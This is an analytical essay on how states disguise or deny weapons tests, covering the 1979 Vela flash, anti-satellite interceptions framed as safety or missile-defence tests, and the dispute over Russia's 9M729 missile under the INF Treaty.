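The United States had launched its Vela satellites between 1963 and 1970 to look for explosions that would break the test ban treaty. Vela 6911, which recorded the 1979 flash, was about 110,000 kilometres up and more than two years past its design life. It carried two light sensors called bhangmeters, one more sensitive than the other.

A nuclear explosion in the air produces two pulses of light. According to Wright and De Geer's *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, X-rays from the explosion heat the surrounding air into a fireball, which grows brighter as its surface expands. The surface also cools, and after a fraction of a millisecond the cooling outweighs the expansion and the light fades. As the shock front at the edge of the fireball cools further, it becomes transparent and lets out light from the hotter interior, and the brightness rises to a second peak.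 The second pulse lasts about 100 times as long as the first and contains 99 per cent of the energy. Natural events might match either the brightness or the timing, but not both.

The timing also indicates the size of the explosion, because a larger fireball takes longer to go through these stages. In 1979 the light reached its minimum after about 5 milliseconds and its second peak after about 53. Three scientists whom the CIA consulted in October put the yield at 1.5 to 2 kilotons and concluded that the signals were consistent with a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. One of them, Richard Garwin, a designer of the first hydrogen bomb, wrote that he would bet two to one on an explosion (Burr and Cohen 2016, *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*), though he later changed his mind.

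### The White House panel and its critics

Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, asked eight scientists to look again. Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the panel. Garwin was a member, as was Wolfgang Panofsky, who had examined the evidence for secret Soviet tests in 1961.

The panel's main objection came from comparing the satellite's two sensors. When both view the same distant light, each reading on one should always go with a particular reading on the other. The panel plotted the paired readings for 12 earlier nuclear explosions and found that they followed a narrow path. The first pulse of the 1979 flash followed it too, but the second did not. A light source close to the satellite could explain the discrepancy, because the sensors were about 30 centimetres apart and would have viewed it from slightly different angles. The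 panel suggested that a tiny meteoroid had struck the satellite and thrown off debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors. The Velas had already recorded about a hundred unexplained signals, which analysts called the "zoo". In May 1980 the panel concluded that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion, though it could not calculate the odds.

Wright and De Geer argue that the comparison was unfair. In every confirmed explosion, variations in the background light reaching a Vela's sensors eventually distorted the second pulse, but the panel's plots left out the distorted part. In a French test of 1974, the sensors' readings drifted apart in much the same way as in 1979, but later, after about 100 milliseconds. The distortion may have begun earlier in 1979 because the satellite was ageing. Nobody could check this, because a memory fault that the panel's report did not mention had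 destroyed the second half of Vela 6911's recordings of nuclear tests between July 1972 and March 1978. The one confirmed explosion that the satellite detected after that was too weak to trigger its less sensitive sensor.

The meteoroid explanation also has problems. Debris could have entered the sensors' view promptly only if the meteoroid had hit one of six particular solar panels out of the satellite's 24, and most of the debris would have flown off in the wrong direction. No known zoo event had a first pulse like that of a nuclear explosion, and none lasted as long as the 1979 flash.

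One of the paper's calculations overstates how unusual the flash was. Of 83 zoo events, 39 were roughly as bright as the 1979 flash or dimmer, and three lasted more than 100 milliseconds. The paper treats the two properties as independent and gives a probability of 0.017 that an event would have both, which it equates to about once in 5,000 events. But 0.017 means about once in 59 events, or once in 16 years of observation by one satellite at the rate in the sample. Brightness and duration alone therefore do not make the flash extraordinary. The case against a zoo event depends on the shape of the first pulse and on the timing of both pulses fitting an explosion of the same size.

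The lack of confirmation from other satellites is also limited evidence against a nuclear explosion. Vela 6911's twin could no longer observe the earth, and the other satellites with suitable sensors may have been pointed elsewhere or had their view blocked by cloud.

### Fallout and underwater sound

An explosion in the air should scatter radioactive debris, but American aircraft found none. *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery*, Cohen and Burr's report on a 2019 conference of former officials, says that John Deutch, under secretary of energy at the time of the flash, recalled that the Air Force took several days to send them, which he called "chillingly bad". New Zealand scientists reported fresh fallout in rainwater and then withdrew the claim because their samples were contaminated.

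Sheep thyroid glands, which concentrate radioactive iodine when the animals eat contaminated grass, provided better evidence. Lester Van Middlesworth of the University of Tennessee had been measuring glands from a Melbourne slaughterhouse for years. De Geer and Wright (2018), in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, a companion to their paper on the flash, reconstructed his measurements from his archived notebooks. Glands from sheep slaughtered on 22 October 1979 contained traces of iodine-131, which nuclear fission produces and which loses half its radioactivity every eight days. Samples from early November may also have contained some. A weather study by US government scientists found that a cloud released near the Prince Edward Islands, South African territory between Africa and Antarctica, would have reached south-eastern Australia on 26 September. Rain fell there that day on land where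 such sheep grazed.

The signal was faint, as one would expect, because over nine-tenths of any iodine-131 produced a month earlier would have decayed by 22 October. Van Middlesworth first thought that he had found no iodine. He changed his mind in February 1980, when he measured the same glands again and the radioactivity had gone, as it should have if it came from iodine-131. The statistical strength of the result was also disputed. He put it at six standard deviations above the background, a naval analyst said five, and a Department of Energy specialist said one. In 1981 they settled on 3.1, which makes a chance fluctuation unlikely, although less so than the original claim implied. De Geer and Wright looked for a civilian source, such as medical iodine, and found no realistic one.

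The US Naval Research Laboratory studied underwater recordings. Sound travels very far through the layer of the ocean where its speed is lowest, because waves that stray above or below bend back towards it. At 02:43 Universal Time, three underwater microphones near Ascension Island, in the Atlantic, picked up a sharp pulse. Its spread in time suggested that it had travelled about 10,000 kilometres, which takes sound in water about 111 minutes, so it would have started at about 00:52, within about a minute of the flash. A station in Newfoundland also detected a signal. The laboratory placed the source near the Prince Edward Islands and thought the sound resembled that of French nuclear tests in the Pacific.

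The match in time is impressive but less precise than it appears, because a 1,000-kilometre error in the distance would shift the starting time by 11 minutes. The pulse also reached Ascension from the south-south-west, although the islands lie to the south-east. De Geer and Wright explain this as an echo off an undersea ridge near the South Sandwich Islands, which fits both the bearing and the distance.

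The Ruina panel dismissed the signals as weak, saying one station had recorded 176 sounds above the background in six and a half days. The laboratory replied that the pulse was more than 300 times as strong as the noise and that it had found no similar pulse in the 30 days before or after. The panel and the laboratory may have been describing different stations, or the direct sound and its echo. Outsiders could not settle the matter because the laboratory's report, which runs to about 300 pages, was still classified when De Geer and Wright published their study.

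Together, the flash, the iodine and the sound make a nuclear explosion by far the most likely explanation. Each could have an innocent cause, but all three would have to coincide in time and point to roughly the same remote place. Most American intelligence agencies had reached a similar view long before the new studies. The CIA put the probability of a test at over 90 per cent, and Jack Varona, a senior official of the Defense Intelligence Agency, called the panel's report a "whitewash, due to political considerations".

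### The case for an Israeli test

None of this evidence shows who was responsible, and De Geer and Wright deliberately do not address the question. Officials first suspected South Africa because it had been preparing a test site and the flash was near its territory. In a study that assumed the flash was a nuclear explosion, the US Director of Central Intelligence (1979) also considered whether India, Pakistan, the Soviet Union or Israel was responsible, or whether South Africa and Israel had conducted a joint test.

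South Africa probably lacked a usable device. At the 2019 conference John Despres, who had followed nuclear proliferation for the CIA, said that it did not have enough enriched uranium for the device it had designed. Anna-Mart van Wyk, a South African historian, thought that it had enough for a test but no complete device. On either account, South Africa could not have carried out the test alone. Israel had both the material and the expertise.

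Several people also pointed to Israel. Burr and Cohen, who favour this explanation, report that Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 of a "growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a device in the ocean near South Africa. Stansfield Turner, his director of central intelligence, later said he had always thought a test was likely, and most probably an Israeli one. The CBS reporter Dan Raviv broadcast the claim that month, relying on an unpublished Israeli book and a member of the Israeli parliament. Anselm Yaron, an Israeli missile engineer visiting Ruina's university, apparently told Ruina something similar. A State Department telegram called what Ruina passed on "quite speculative".

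Israel is therefore the strongest suspect, mostly by elimination. Nobody has produced debris that could reveal the device's design, a record of a ship at the site, an Israeli document or a public first-hand account by a participant. The National Security Agency searched its intercepted communications and found nothing relevant. Carter's diary only repeats what he had heard from his advisers. Gerard Smith, his ambassador for non-proliferation, told a congressional committee in October 1979 that there was as much evidence against Israel as against South Africa, "i.e., none". Evidence since then has mainly strengthened the case that there was an explosion, rather than the case that Israel was responsible.

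If Israel did test a weapon, it probably wanted data more than it wanted the test to be noticed. The area was remote, a storm was approaching, and it was just before four in the morning on the nearest islands. The 12 people at the weather and research station on Marion Island, one of the Prince Edward Islands, could have slept through a small explosion behind the island's volcano.

### What Israel had promised Washington

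Israel has said since the 1960s that it will not be the first country to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In 1968 Yitzhak Rabin, then ambassador in Washington, told the Pentagon official Paul Warnke that a device Israel had neither tested nor announced would not count as "introduced". By that definition, Israel could build a bomb without breaking its pledge.

President Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, reached a private understanding in September 1969. Burr and Cohen describe it as American acceptance of Israel's nuclear status as long as Israel remained ambiguous and kept a low profile. This restraint pledge was unusual because it limited what Israel could show more than what it could own. A test that became public would have broken the pledge and forced the United States to stop pretending not to know about Israel's nuclear status. The immediate purpose of the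 ambiguity was to manage relations with Washington, whether or not it also deters Israel's enemies.

### Why Washington avoided a finding

The Carter administration had several reasons to prefer uncertainty. Carter had overseen the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel only six months before the flash. A finding against Israel would have endangered the treaty and raised the question of sanctions under American non-proliferation law. A finding against South Africa would have strengthened African demands for wider sanctions while Washington was trying to persuade Pretoria to join the NPT. Britain, which was hosting talks on Rhodesia's future, worried that a leak would harm them.

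The US government told its closest allies within days but said nothing publicly until the story leaked on 25 October. State Department officials had already noted that delay might look like a cover-up. After the panel reported its first conclusions in January 1980, the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, told the US embassy in South Africa to try again for a nuclear agreement. Leonard Weiss, who worked on non-proliferation for a senator, recalls a State Department official warning him that continuing to call the event a test would destroy his reputation.

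None of this proves that the panel distorted its findings. Richard Muller, its youngest member, insists that nobody put pressure on it. Despres thought that pressure would have been unnecessary, because the administration required more proof before acting than the intelligence could supply. The panel's instructions probably mattered more. Press had asked it to consider natural causes and false alarms, and a nuclear analyst, Jerry Mullins, remembered Ruina saying years later that his job had been to see if there was "any other explanation than a nuclear explosion". Muller said that Ruina's remark did not represent the views of the other members. A group with that task could honestly conclude that the evidence fell short of proof, and the administration could then treat the matter as unresolved.

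It had done something similar in 1977. American diplomats asked Israel for a full account of its nuclear dealings with South Africa. Israel denied any cooperation on weapons and avoided the rest of the question, and Carter decided not to press. Smith warned that if awkward connections were discovered later, the United States would struggle to explain why it had accepted such a limited answer.

### South Africa's test site and its plan for disclosure

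That inquiry followed the Soviet Union's discovery, in August 1977, of what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviets told the United States, whose own intelligence soon confirmed it. South Africa had drilled deep shafts and was preparing to fire a device without its uranium core. It abandoned the site under pressure from both superpowers and France. That October its prime minister, John Vorster, assured Carter that South Africa had not developed a nuclear explosive device and did not intend to do so "for any purpose". This ruled out even an Indian-style peaceful explosion, which South African officials had first used to justify their own research. The assurance was false, and by 1989 South Africa had built six bombs.

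Its government had meanwhile adopted a plan for disclosing its nuclear weapons in stages. At first it would neither confirm nor deny that it had them. If Soviet-backed forces seriously threatened the country, it would tell the United States and perhaps other Western governments privately, in the hope that they would intervene to prevent the weapons' use. If that failed, it would announce the weapons publicly or test one underground. States usually reveal such a capability by testing it, but under this plan other governments would learn of the weapons before any test. In the late 1980s engineers reopened one of the Kalahari shafts under cover of a large shed so that a test could be carried out at short notice.

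South Africa never went beyond the first stage. It dismantled its bombs and joined the NPT in 1991, and President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme to parliament in March 1993. He said that South Africa had never carried out a secret nuclear test, which fits the evidence that it had no complete device in 1979. His claim that it had not cooperated with another country on nuclear weapons is harder to accept, because South African sources have since confirmed that Israel supplied tritium, a form of hydrogen used to boost nuclear weapons, and received uranium in return. His speech therefore does not rule out that South Africa helped Israel with a test.

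## Anti-satellite tests presented as something else, 2007 to 2022

Between 2007 and 2021, China, the United States, India and Russia each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile. These tests are much harder to hide than a small explosion over a remote ocean, because radar can track the fragments while they remain in orbit. Governments disagreed about what the missiles were for. The United States described its interception as a safety measure, and China described several later launches, which hit nothing in orbit, as missile defence or science.

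### The pause after 1985

*Through a Glass, Darkly* (Weeden, 2014), by a former US Air Force officer who had trained the military's satellite trackers, traces the history of both superpowers' anti-satellite tests during the Cold War. The main Soviet weapon entered orbit, manoeuvred close to its target and exploded. The Soviet Union last tested it in June 1982, and in August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space as long as other countries held back. The American weapon was a direct-ascent interceptor, which a missile carried straight into the satellite's path without going into orbit. In September 1985 a missile fired from an F-15 fighter destroyed an American satellite called Solwind, creating 285 pieces of debris large enough to track. Congress then restricted the tests, the Air Force aimed its last two missiles at stars,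 and the programme ended in 1988.

Neither country is known to have destroyed another satellite for more than 20 years, although they never signed an agreement not to. The Soviet Union may have kept testing in secret. It began work on its own air-launched missile, Kontakt, in 1984, and most analysts think the project ended before any tests. But a test pilot said in an interview that aircraft had fired the missile at a target in space several times, and that it blew up short of the target so that the United States would not notice. If he was right, these tests were of a kind that Andropov's pledge seemed to rule out.

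China had made no comparable promise, so its own test broke no pledge, but it did embarrass Chinese diplomats. Ball, in *Assessing China's ASAT program*, calls China a prominent advocate of preventing an arms race in space. In February 2008 China and Russia proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space or using force against satellites, but their draft did not ban tests of ground-based missiles.

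### China's test of January 2007

In 2005 and 2006, China launched a missile that American intelligence calls the SC-19, without hitting anything. The US government knew about both launches and kept quiet. On 11 January 2007, an SC-19 from the Xichang space centre struck Fengyun-1C, an old Chinese weather satellite, at an altitude of about 860 kilometres. Weeden counted 3,280 trackable pieces of debris. Fragments can take decades to fall from that height because the air is so thin. Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* gives a later total of over 3,500, more than 2,500 of which were still in orbit 18 years after the test.

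*Aviation Week* broke the story about a week after the test, and Arms Control Wonk's *Chinese ASAT Likely Made Massive Debris* (2007) reported that the White House had confirmed the test and complained to Beijing. China's foreign ministry did not acknowledge the test until 23 January, when it said that the test was not directed at any country and that China would not join an arms race in space. Since China could not have expected to hide so much debris, some foreign analysts suspected that the foreign ministry had not known about the test beforehand. The United States learned from the test that China could hit a satellite in low orbit, but it learned little from the late, bland statement about when China might do so.

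### The interception of USA-193

The American reconnaissance satellite USA-193 failed soon after its launch in December 2006 and began to fall. On 14 February 2008 US officials announced that they would shoot it down, because its tank of hydrazine, a toxic rocket fuel, might survive re-entry and land near people. A week later the cruiser *Lake Erie* hit the satellite with an SM-3, an interceptor designed to stop ballistic missiles.

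The United States contrasted its conduct with China's, pointing out that it had given notice, struck at only 247 kilometres, and disabled the missile's third stage to reduce the speed of the collision. It predicted that nearly all the debris would burn up within two days and the rest within 40. But Weeden found that only two of the 174 tracked pieces had come down after a week, and that the last did so in October 2009, because the collision had thrown some of them into much higher orbits. The damage was still far less than China had caused.

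Many outside experts did not believe the safety explanation. The New Atlantis' *Down in Flames*, which defends that explanation, lists the motives that commentators proposed instead: destroying secret circuit boards, hiding a nuclear power unit, or answering China's test. The Space Review describes a widespread view that the operation was "space muscle flexing" with a clumsy cover story. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *For the Pentagon, it's easy being green* thought the tank would break open and the hydrazine would disperse about 100 kilometres up.

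Yousaf Butt, a Harvard scientist, obtained the official risk study under freedom of information law. According to UPI's *Satellite shooting unneeded says scientist* (2008), he found its model oversimplified and biased against the possibility that the tank would burn up. Arms Control Wonk (2008) added that NASA's one-dimensional model worked well for simple tumbling spheres but was probably less accurate than a European model for an object like this tank. These criticisms suggest the danger was smaller than officials claimed, but they don't show that officials lied. The New Atlantis also notes that the military briefed the relevant congressional committees and none objected.

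The choice of missile is also ambiguous evidence. A Missile Defense Agency official told The Space Review that the agency had been working "on the margins of a system well engineered for a different job". The SM-3 had barely reached a satellite that was about to fall out of orbit. This counts against the idea that the test unveiled a practical new weapon, but the United States had still shown that it could turn a missile-defence interceptor against a satellite within weeks.

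Officials may well have been both worried about the fuel and pleased to have a reason to try the shot. Whatever the motive, other governments could learn about the capability. Forden (2008), in *4 Questions from Geoff Forden*, reported that China and Russia had already expressed concern about a thinly disguised weapon test. Podvig (2008), in *The U.S. satellite shootdown*, called it a test of an anti-satellite capability in all but name and thought it would increase distrust of the United States. The US government said it had modified the software of three missiles for the operation and changed it back afterwards. Nobody outside the government can check this, so Weeden expects rivals to treat any ship with these interceptors as a possible threat to satellites.

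### Why missile defence makes a good explanation

A long-range ballistic missile spends most of its flight coasting through space at about the height and speed of a low satellite. A "midcourse" defence tries to destroy the warhead during this phase. It needs a rocket that can reach the target, sensors that can predict the target's path, and a kill vehicle that can steer into it. An anti-satellite weapon needs the same three things, and Weeden says the software is typically the only difference. A satellite is often the easier target, since it carries no decoys and follows a predictable orbit. Defences that attack a missile just after launch, or in the last minutes of its fall, are of little use against satellites.

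Outside analysts estimated that the 2008 version of the SM-3 could reach an altitude of about 600 kilometres, which is below most satellites. They put the reach of a later version, developed with Japan, at 1,450 to 2,350 kilometres, high enough for nearly every satellite in low orbit.

A state that wants to practise hitting satellites can fire a ballistic missile as a target, intercept it in space, and announce a missile-defence test. The debris soon falls back to earth. The missile-defence label is harder to disprove than India's 1974 claim that its nuclear explosion was peaceful, because the same test serves both purposes.

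The United States was also badly placed to object. A US Air Force textbook called China's SC-19 a "kinetic energy weapon" and the SM-3 a "low-altitude, direct-ascent interceptor", although both descriptions fit both missiles. Weeden suggests that Washington kept quiet about Chinese tests partly to avoid criticism of its own missile defences and partly to protect its intelligence sources.

### The Chinese launches of 2010 to 2014

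On 11 January 2010 China intercepted a ballistic target in space and called it a missile-defence test. An American official confirmed that sensors had detected two launches and a collision above the atmosphere. A State Department cable leaked in 2011 identified the interceptor as the SC-19, the missile that had destroyed the weather satellite. China announced a similar test in January 2013, and many analysts concluded that it had used the SC-19 again.

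Neither test left lasting debris. Weeden argues that the outcry in 2007 and the example of USA-193 may have persuaded China to stop hitting satellites. But China had also shown by then that the missile could hit one, so its engineers had less to gain from hitting another.

The launch from Xichang on 13 May 2013 was harder to interpret. The Chinese Academy of Sciences said a sounding rocket, a small research rocket that does not go into orbit, had released barium powder at 10,000 kilometres to study the earth's magnetic field. The US government said the rocket had flown nearly to geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where satellites keep pace with the earth's rotation. Many important military satellites operate there. Unnamed American officials called the launch a test of a new anti-satellite missile.

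Weeden first tried to identify the rocket. Photographs taken from Hong Kong show a plume much larger than a sounding rocket usually makes. One of Xichang's two official launch pads was under renovation, and the other had launched a satellite 12 days earlier, too recently for another large rocket to be prepared there. But a commercial satellite image from 3 April shows a mobile missile launcher on a newer, unacknowledged pad.

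He then used a calculation by the physicist David Wright to test the claims about altitude. China's published warning to aircraft gave the rocket's direction. If the earth did not rotate, a rocket on that path would have come down at the equator about 7,200 kilometres from Xichang. American officials said that objects from the launch had re-entered over the Indian Ocean, about 8,500 kilometres west of that point. The earth's surface takes about five hours to turn that far at the equator, so the rocket must have stayed up for roughly that long.

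Wright found that a flight peaking at 10,000 kilometres would last only about two hours, during which the earth would turn some 3,300 kilometres, so the objects would come down over the western Pacific. A flight peaking at 30,000 kilometres would last 6.7 hours and end over the Indian Ocean. The argument is sound if the American account of the re-entry is true, but the United States never published the exact location.

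Both governments may have been telling the truth about the altitude. China gave the altitude at which the rocket released the barium but not the rocket's peak altitude, so a real experiment could have provided cover for a missile test. The United States had done something similar when it passed off its first spy satellites as a scientific programme called Discoverer. Weeden concludes that the evidence strongly suggests an anti-satellite test but does not prove it. China could have strengthened its account by identifying the rocket or publishing the scientific results.

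In the same paper, published in March 2014, he warned that continued American silence would imply that such tests were acceptable as long as they left no lasting debris. China announced another missile-defence test on 23 July 2014. This time the State Department publicly called it a non-destructive test of an anti-satellite weapon, but China did not change its description.

### India, Russia and the American pledge

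India used a missile-defence interceptor to destroy one of its own satellites at an altitude of about 280 kilometres on 27 March 2019. Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced the test on television the same day and said that India had become a space power. A Chinese expert interviewed by Sooi (2023) in *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* thought that India wanted to show it was one of the major space powers more than to deter any one country. India could not easily have shown this if it had presented the test as something else.

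Russia had tested its Nudol missile several times against empty points in space before using it to destroy a defunct Soviet satellite on 15 November 2021. The collision created about 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests* notes that the test endangered the seven people aboard the International Space Station, two of them Russian. Russia acknowledged the test the next day but denied that it had posed any danger.

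On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American response, a commitment "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing" and a call for other countries to do the same (White House, *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space*, 2022). Canada followed in May, and Sooi counted 37 states with such pledges by October 2023. On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make the commitment. Of the four countries that had destroyed satellites with missiles, the United States voted in favour, China and Russia voted against, and India abstained.

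The resolution is not binding, and voting for it does not count as making the pledge. A South African diplomat told Sooi that developing countries often lack the technical and legal experts needed to assess such a pledge. Most of the states that made it had no anti-satellite missiles.

### Why a pledge was possible, and what it permits

The debris helps explain why a pledge emerged in this area. It threatens every country's satellites, including the tester's own, and reveals the test. One Western official told Sooi that the commitment was attractive because other states could verify it. The 1963 nuclear test ban likewise covered only the tests that were easiest to detect.

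The United States also gave up little by making the pledge. It had already shown that it could destroy a satellite, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that such tests achieve little. Russia and China objected that countries with proven weapons would keep their advantage over those without. The objection has some merit for other countries, but Russia and China had proven weapons themselves. An expert on China's position gave Sooi a more convincing reason for China's vote, saying that the option of a destructive test has deterrent value even if China never uses it.

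The pledge covers only "destructive" tests, so a country can still fire a missile at an empty point in space, as the Carnegie Endowment (2022) points out and as Russia did before 2021. It would also allow China's interceptions of ballistic targets. The term "direct-ascent" excludes weapons that enter orbit first, as well as lasers and jamming. Because the pledge covers only "testing", it does not ban building the missiles or using them in war.

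The pledge might not even rule out another interception like that of USA-193 in 2008. The same Chinese expert noted that the United States had never admitted that the interception was a test, and could justify another in the same way. Russia complained that nobody had defined an anti-satellite test or said how it differed from a missile-defence test. These are fair criticisms of the text, but a country that had made the pledge would probably find it harder to persuade others that a second interception was only a safety measure.

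The Trump administration inherited the pledge in January 2025, and its commitment to it is unclear. Early that year Trump ordered a new missile-defence system that would include space-based interceptors, according to *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026). Such interceptors could probably attack satellites too, and a pledge about direct-ascent missiles would not cover them. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) discusses reports that China may have a new direct-ascent interceptor, but does not list a new destructive missile test among the year's main developments. It counts 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from anti-satellite tests by the four countries, of which 2,773 are still in orbit.

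## Russia's 9M729 missile and the end of the INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. Unlike pledges not to destroy satellites in tests, which are voluntary and uninspected, the treaty was legally binding, and it was the first superpower agreement to provide for intrusive inspections. American officials later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, and of arranging its tests so that each one looked legal. Russia eventually admitted that the missile existed but has always denied that it broke the treaty.

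### What the treaty banned and allowed

The treaty barred both sides from keeping, building or flight-testing ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Similar missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft remained legal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846.

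Inspectors could make 20 short-notice visits a year at first and 10 a year by the end, but only to sites listed in the treaty. The inspections ended in May 2001, and each government then had to rely on its own satellites and other sensors.

Two rules in the treaty (text in Reagan Library, 1987) became important later. One allowed a country to test a naval or air-launched cruise missile from land if the launcher was fixed, used only for testing and distinguishable from an operational ground launcher. The other defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out. A cruise missile can turn or stop short, so a short test flight does not prove that the missile has a short range.

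### Two series of tests

On 30 November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, gave reporters what The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) called the most detailed American description of the violation so far. According to his statement, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia had begun developing the 9M729 in secret, probably by the mid-2000s, and had finished testing it by 2015. Russia first flew the missile from a fixed launcher to a range of "well over 500 kilometers", he said, and then flew the same missile from a mobile launcher to a range of less than 500 kilometres.

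Neither the long flights nor the short flights would have shown a violation on their own. The long flights came from a fixed launcher, which Russia was entitled to use for testing a naval missile, and Russia was developing other cruise missiles at the time. The short flights came from a mobile launcher, so the missile was clearly meant for use on land, but the treaty allowed land-based missiles with ranges below 500 kilometres.

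The flights reveal a violation only if the same missile made both kinds. The mobile launches then show that it was a ground weapon, and the long flights show that it had a forbidden range. The long flights are also no longer exempt, because the exemption covered only missiles not meant for use from the ground.

The American case therefore depends on whether Coats's analysts identified the missile correctly, and he did not explain how they identified it. His account fits what Rose Gottemoeller, an under secretary of state, told Congress in 2015. She said the United States had known since 2008 that Russia was testing a cruise missile, but had learned only later in the test series that it was ground-launched. But both officials relied on the same intelligence, so her account does not independently confirm his.

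Coats thought Russia had designed the test programme to disguise what it was doing. The order of the tests is weak evidence for this, because engineers might well begin with a fixed stand and move on to a vehicle. The mobile launches are more suspicious because, by his account, they all stayed below 500 kilometres. An army would normally want to test a new weapon at full range from the launcher it will use in war.

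### Years of accusation

The Obama administration told members of Congress of its concerns in late 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013 and briefed its NATO allies in January 2014. It made the accusation public that July, in a State Department report that neither named the missile nor gave any evidence. Two Republican senators had already asked whether officials had kept quiet to protect New START, a 2010 treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons. Gottemoeller's account explains the silence in 2008, but not why officials waited more than a year after briefing Congress before confronting Moscow.

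Outside experts mostly guessed wrong about which missile the State Department meant. Some suspected an existing short-range cruise missile and others a ballistic missile called the RS-26, but American officials eventually ruled out both. Another theory was that Russia had tested a naval missile from a prohibited kind of launcher. In October 2014 a Russian press report quoted a defence ministry source as saying that a cruise missile had flown 2,600 kilometres the year before, and that it was a naval weapon fired from land to save money. This explanation would have let Russia present the long flights as naval tests, though the Americans would presumably have responded by asking about the mobile launches. The Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that Russian diplomats had offered it to them.

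Russia denied any violation and complained that the United States had given no details. The United States said it had privately given Russia many, including the test coordinates and the names of the companies that built the missile. Coats said that Russia kept asking for more to find out how the United States had detected the programme.

Russia apparently began to deploy the missile in December 2016. Christopher Ford, a White House official, publicly named it as the 9M729 in November 2017, according to *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Coats said Russia acknowledged the missile only after this, while insisting that its range was legal.

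America's allies were slower to publicly declare a Russian violation. As late as October 2018, NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said only that a violation was "the most plausible assessment". NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the American finding outright on 4 December, four days after Coats's statement. They had received classified briefings for years, and Trump had already announced that the United States would withdraw, so something other than the published evidence probably persuaded them.

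### The canister at Patriot Park

On 23 January 2019 Russia invited foreign military attachés and journalists to a military theme park outside Moscow. According to TWZ's *Russia shows off parts of its controversial cruise missile system*, Russia displayed two launch canisters and one launch vehicle, but not the missile itself. No American or other NATO officials attended.

Lieutenant-General Mikhail Matveyevsky, the head of Russia's missile and artillery forces, said that the 9M729 was a modernised version of the older 9M728. In *Russia's new missile does not violate INF Treaty*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, he said that a bigger warhead and a new guidance system had made the missile longer and heavier, which reduced its range from 490 to 480 kilometres. He also said that the factory supplied each missile with its fuel and that troops could not add any.

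Matveyevsky also said that, apart from long-range strategic missiles, every surface-to-surface missile launched from the Kapustin Yar test range between 2008 and 2014 had stayed within the treaty's limit. Podvig (2019), in *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile*, considered this a very strong statement because it seemed to contradict the American account directly. He ruled out the possibility that Russia had tested the missile elsewhere, because Coats had said it was tested at the same site as permitted missiles. He also noticed that the table shown at the briefing left out naval missiles. If Russia had recorded the 9M729's long flights as naval tests, Matveyevsky's statement could have been literally true but misleading.

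Podvig wanted the United States to say exactly which part of the Russian statement was false, but he doubted that it would. Instead, the United States said that a canister on display gave no information about the missile's range.

Eight days earlier, Russia had offered a fuller demonstration of the missile in return for American proof that launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy every 9M729. Experts who examined the missile closely might have been able to estimate how much fuel it held, but they could not have been sure it was identical to the ones Russia had tested. The refusal was therefore defensible on technical grounds, but it gave up the only inspection on offer.

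### Russia's counter-charges

Russia accused the United States of three violations of the INF Treaty. It had raised at least one of these complaints years before the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014, so it did not invent all of them in response.

Russia's most serious counter-charge concerned the Mk-41, a launcher that the US Navy uses for both missile-defence interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States installed Mk-41 launchers on land at a missile-defence site in Romania, which became operational in 2016, and planned a second site in Poland. Russia argued that these launchers could fire Tomahawks, which the treaty would prohibit on land because of their range. The United States replied that the land version lacked the necessary software and equipment, and that nobody had ever tested a Tomahawk from it. Russia's military concern was reasonable, but its legal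 case was weak. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the launchers did not meet the treaty's definition of a prohibited launcher. It acknowledged, however, that the definition was somewhat circular and that Russia would be hard to convince, since the treaty did not require the land and sea versions to look different from the outside.

Russia also objected to rockets the United States used as targets in missile-defence tests. One of them, the Hera, used engines from old long-range missiles and flew about 1,000 kilometres. The treaty expressly allowed such rockets for research if they used permitted engines and flew from fixed launchers at declared sites. This was the weakest of Russia's charges, although the exemption let the United States keep launching rockets with a forbidden range because they carried no weapons.

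The complaint about armed drones had more support in the treaty's wording. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that uses aerodynamic lift, and an armed drone fits this description quite well. American officials answered that drones can be reused and that pilots on the ground control them. The first point is sensible because a missile destroys itself in the attack, but the treaty did not mention reuse. The second is less persuasive because nobody is on board. Neither side had probably thought about armed drones in 1987.

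The three charges would not have made the 9M729 legal even if they were all correct, but they made it easier for Russia to present the dispute as one between two countries with similar complaints.

### Violation, China and withdrawal

President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. Washington gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, Russia suspended its participation the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

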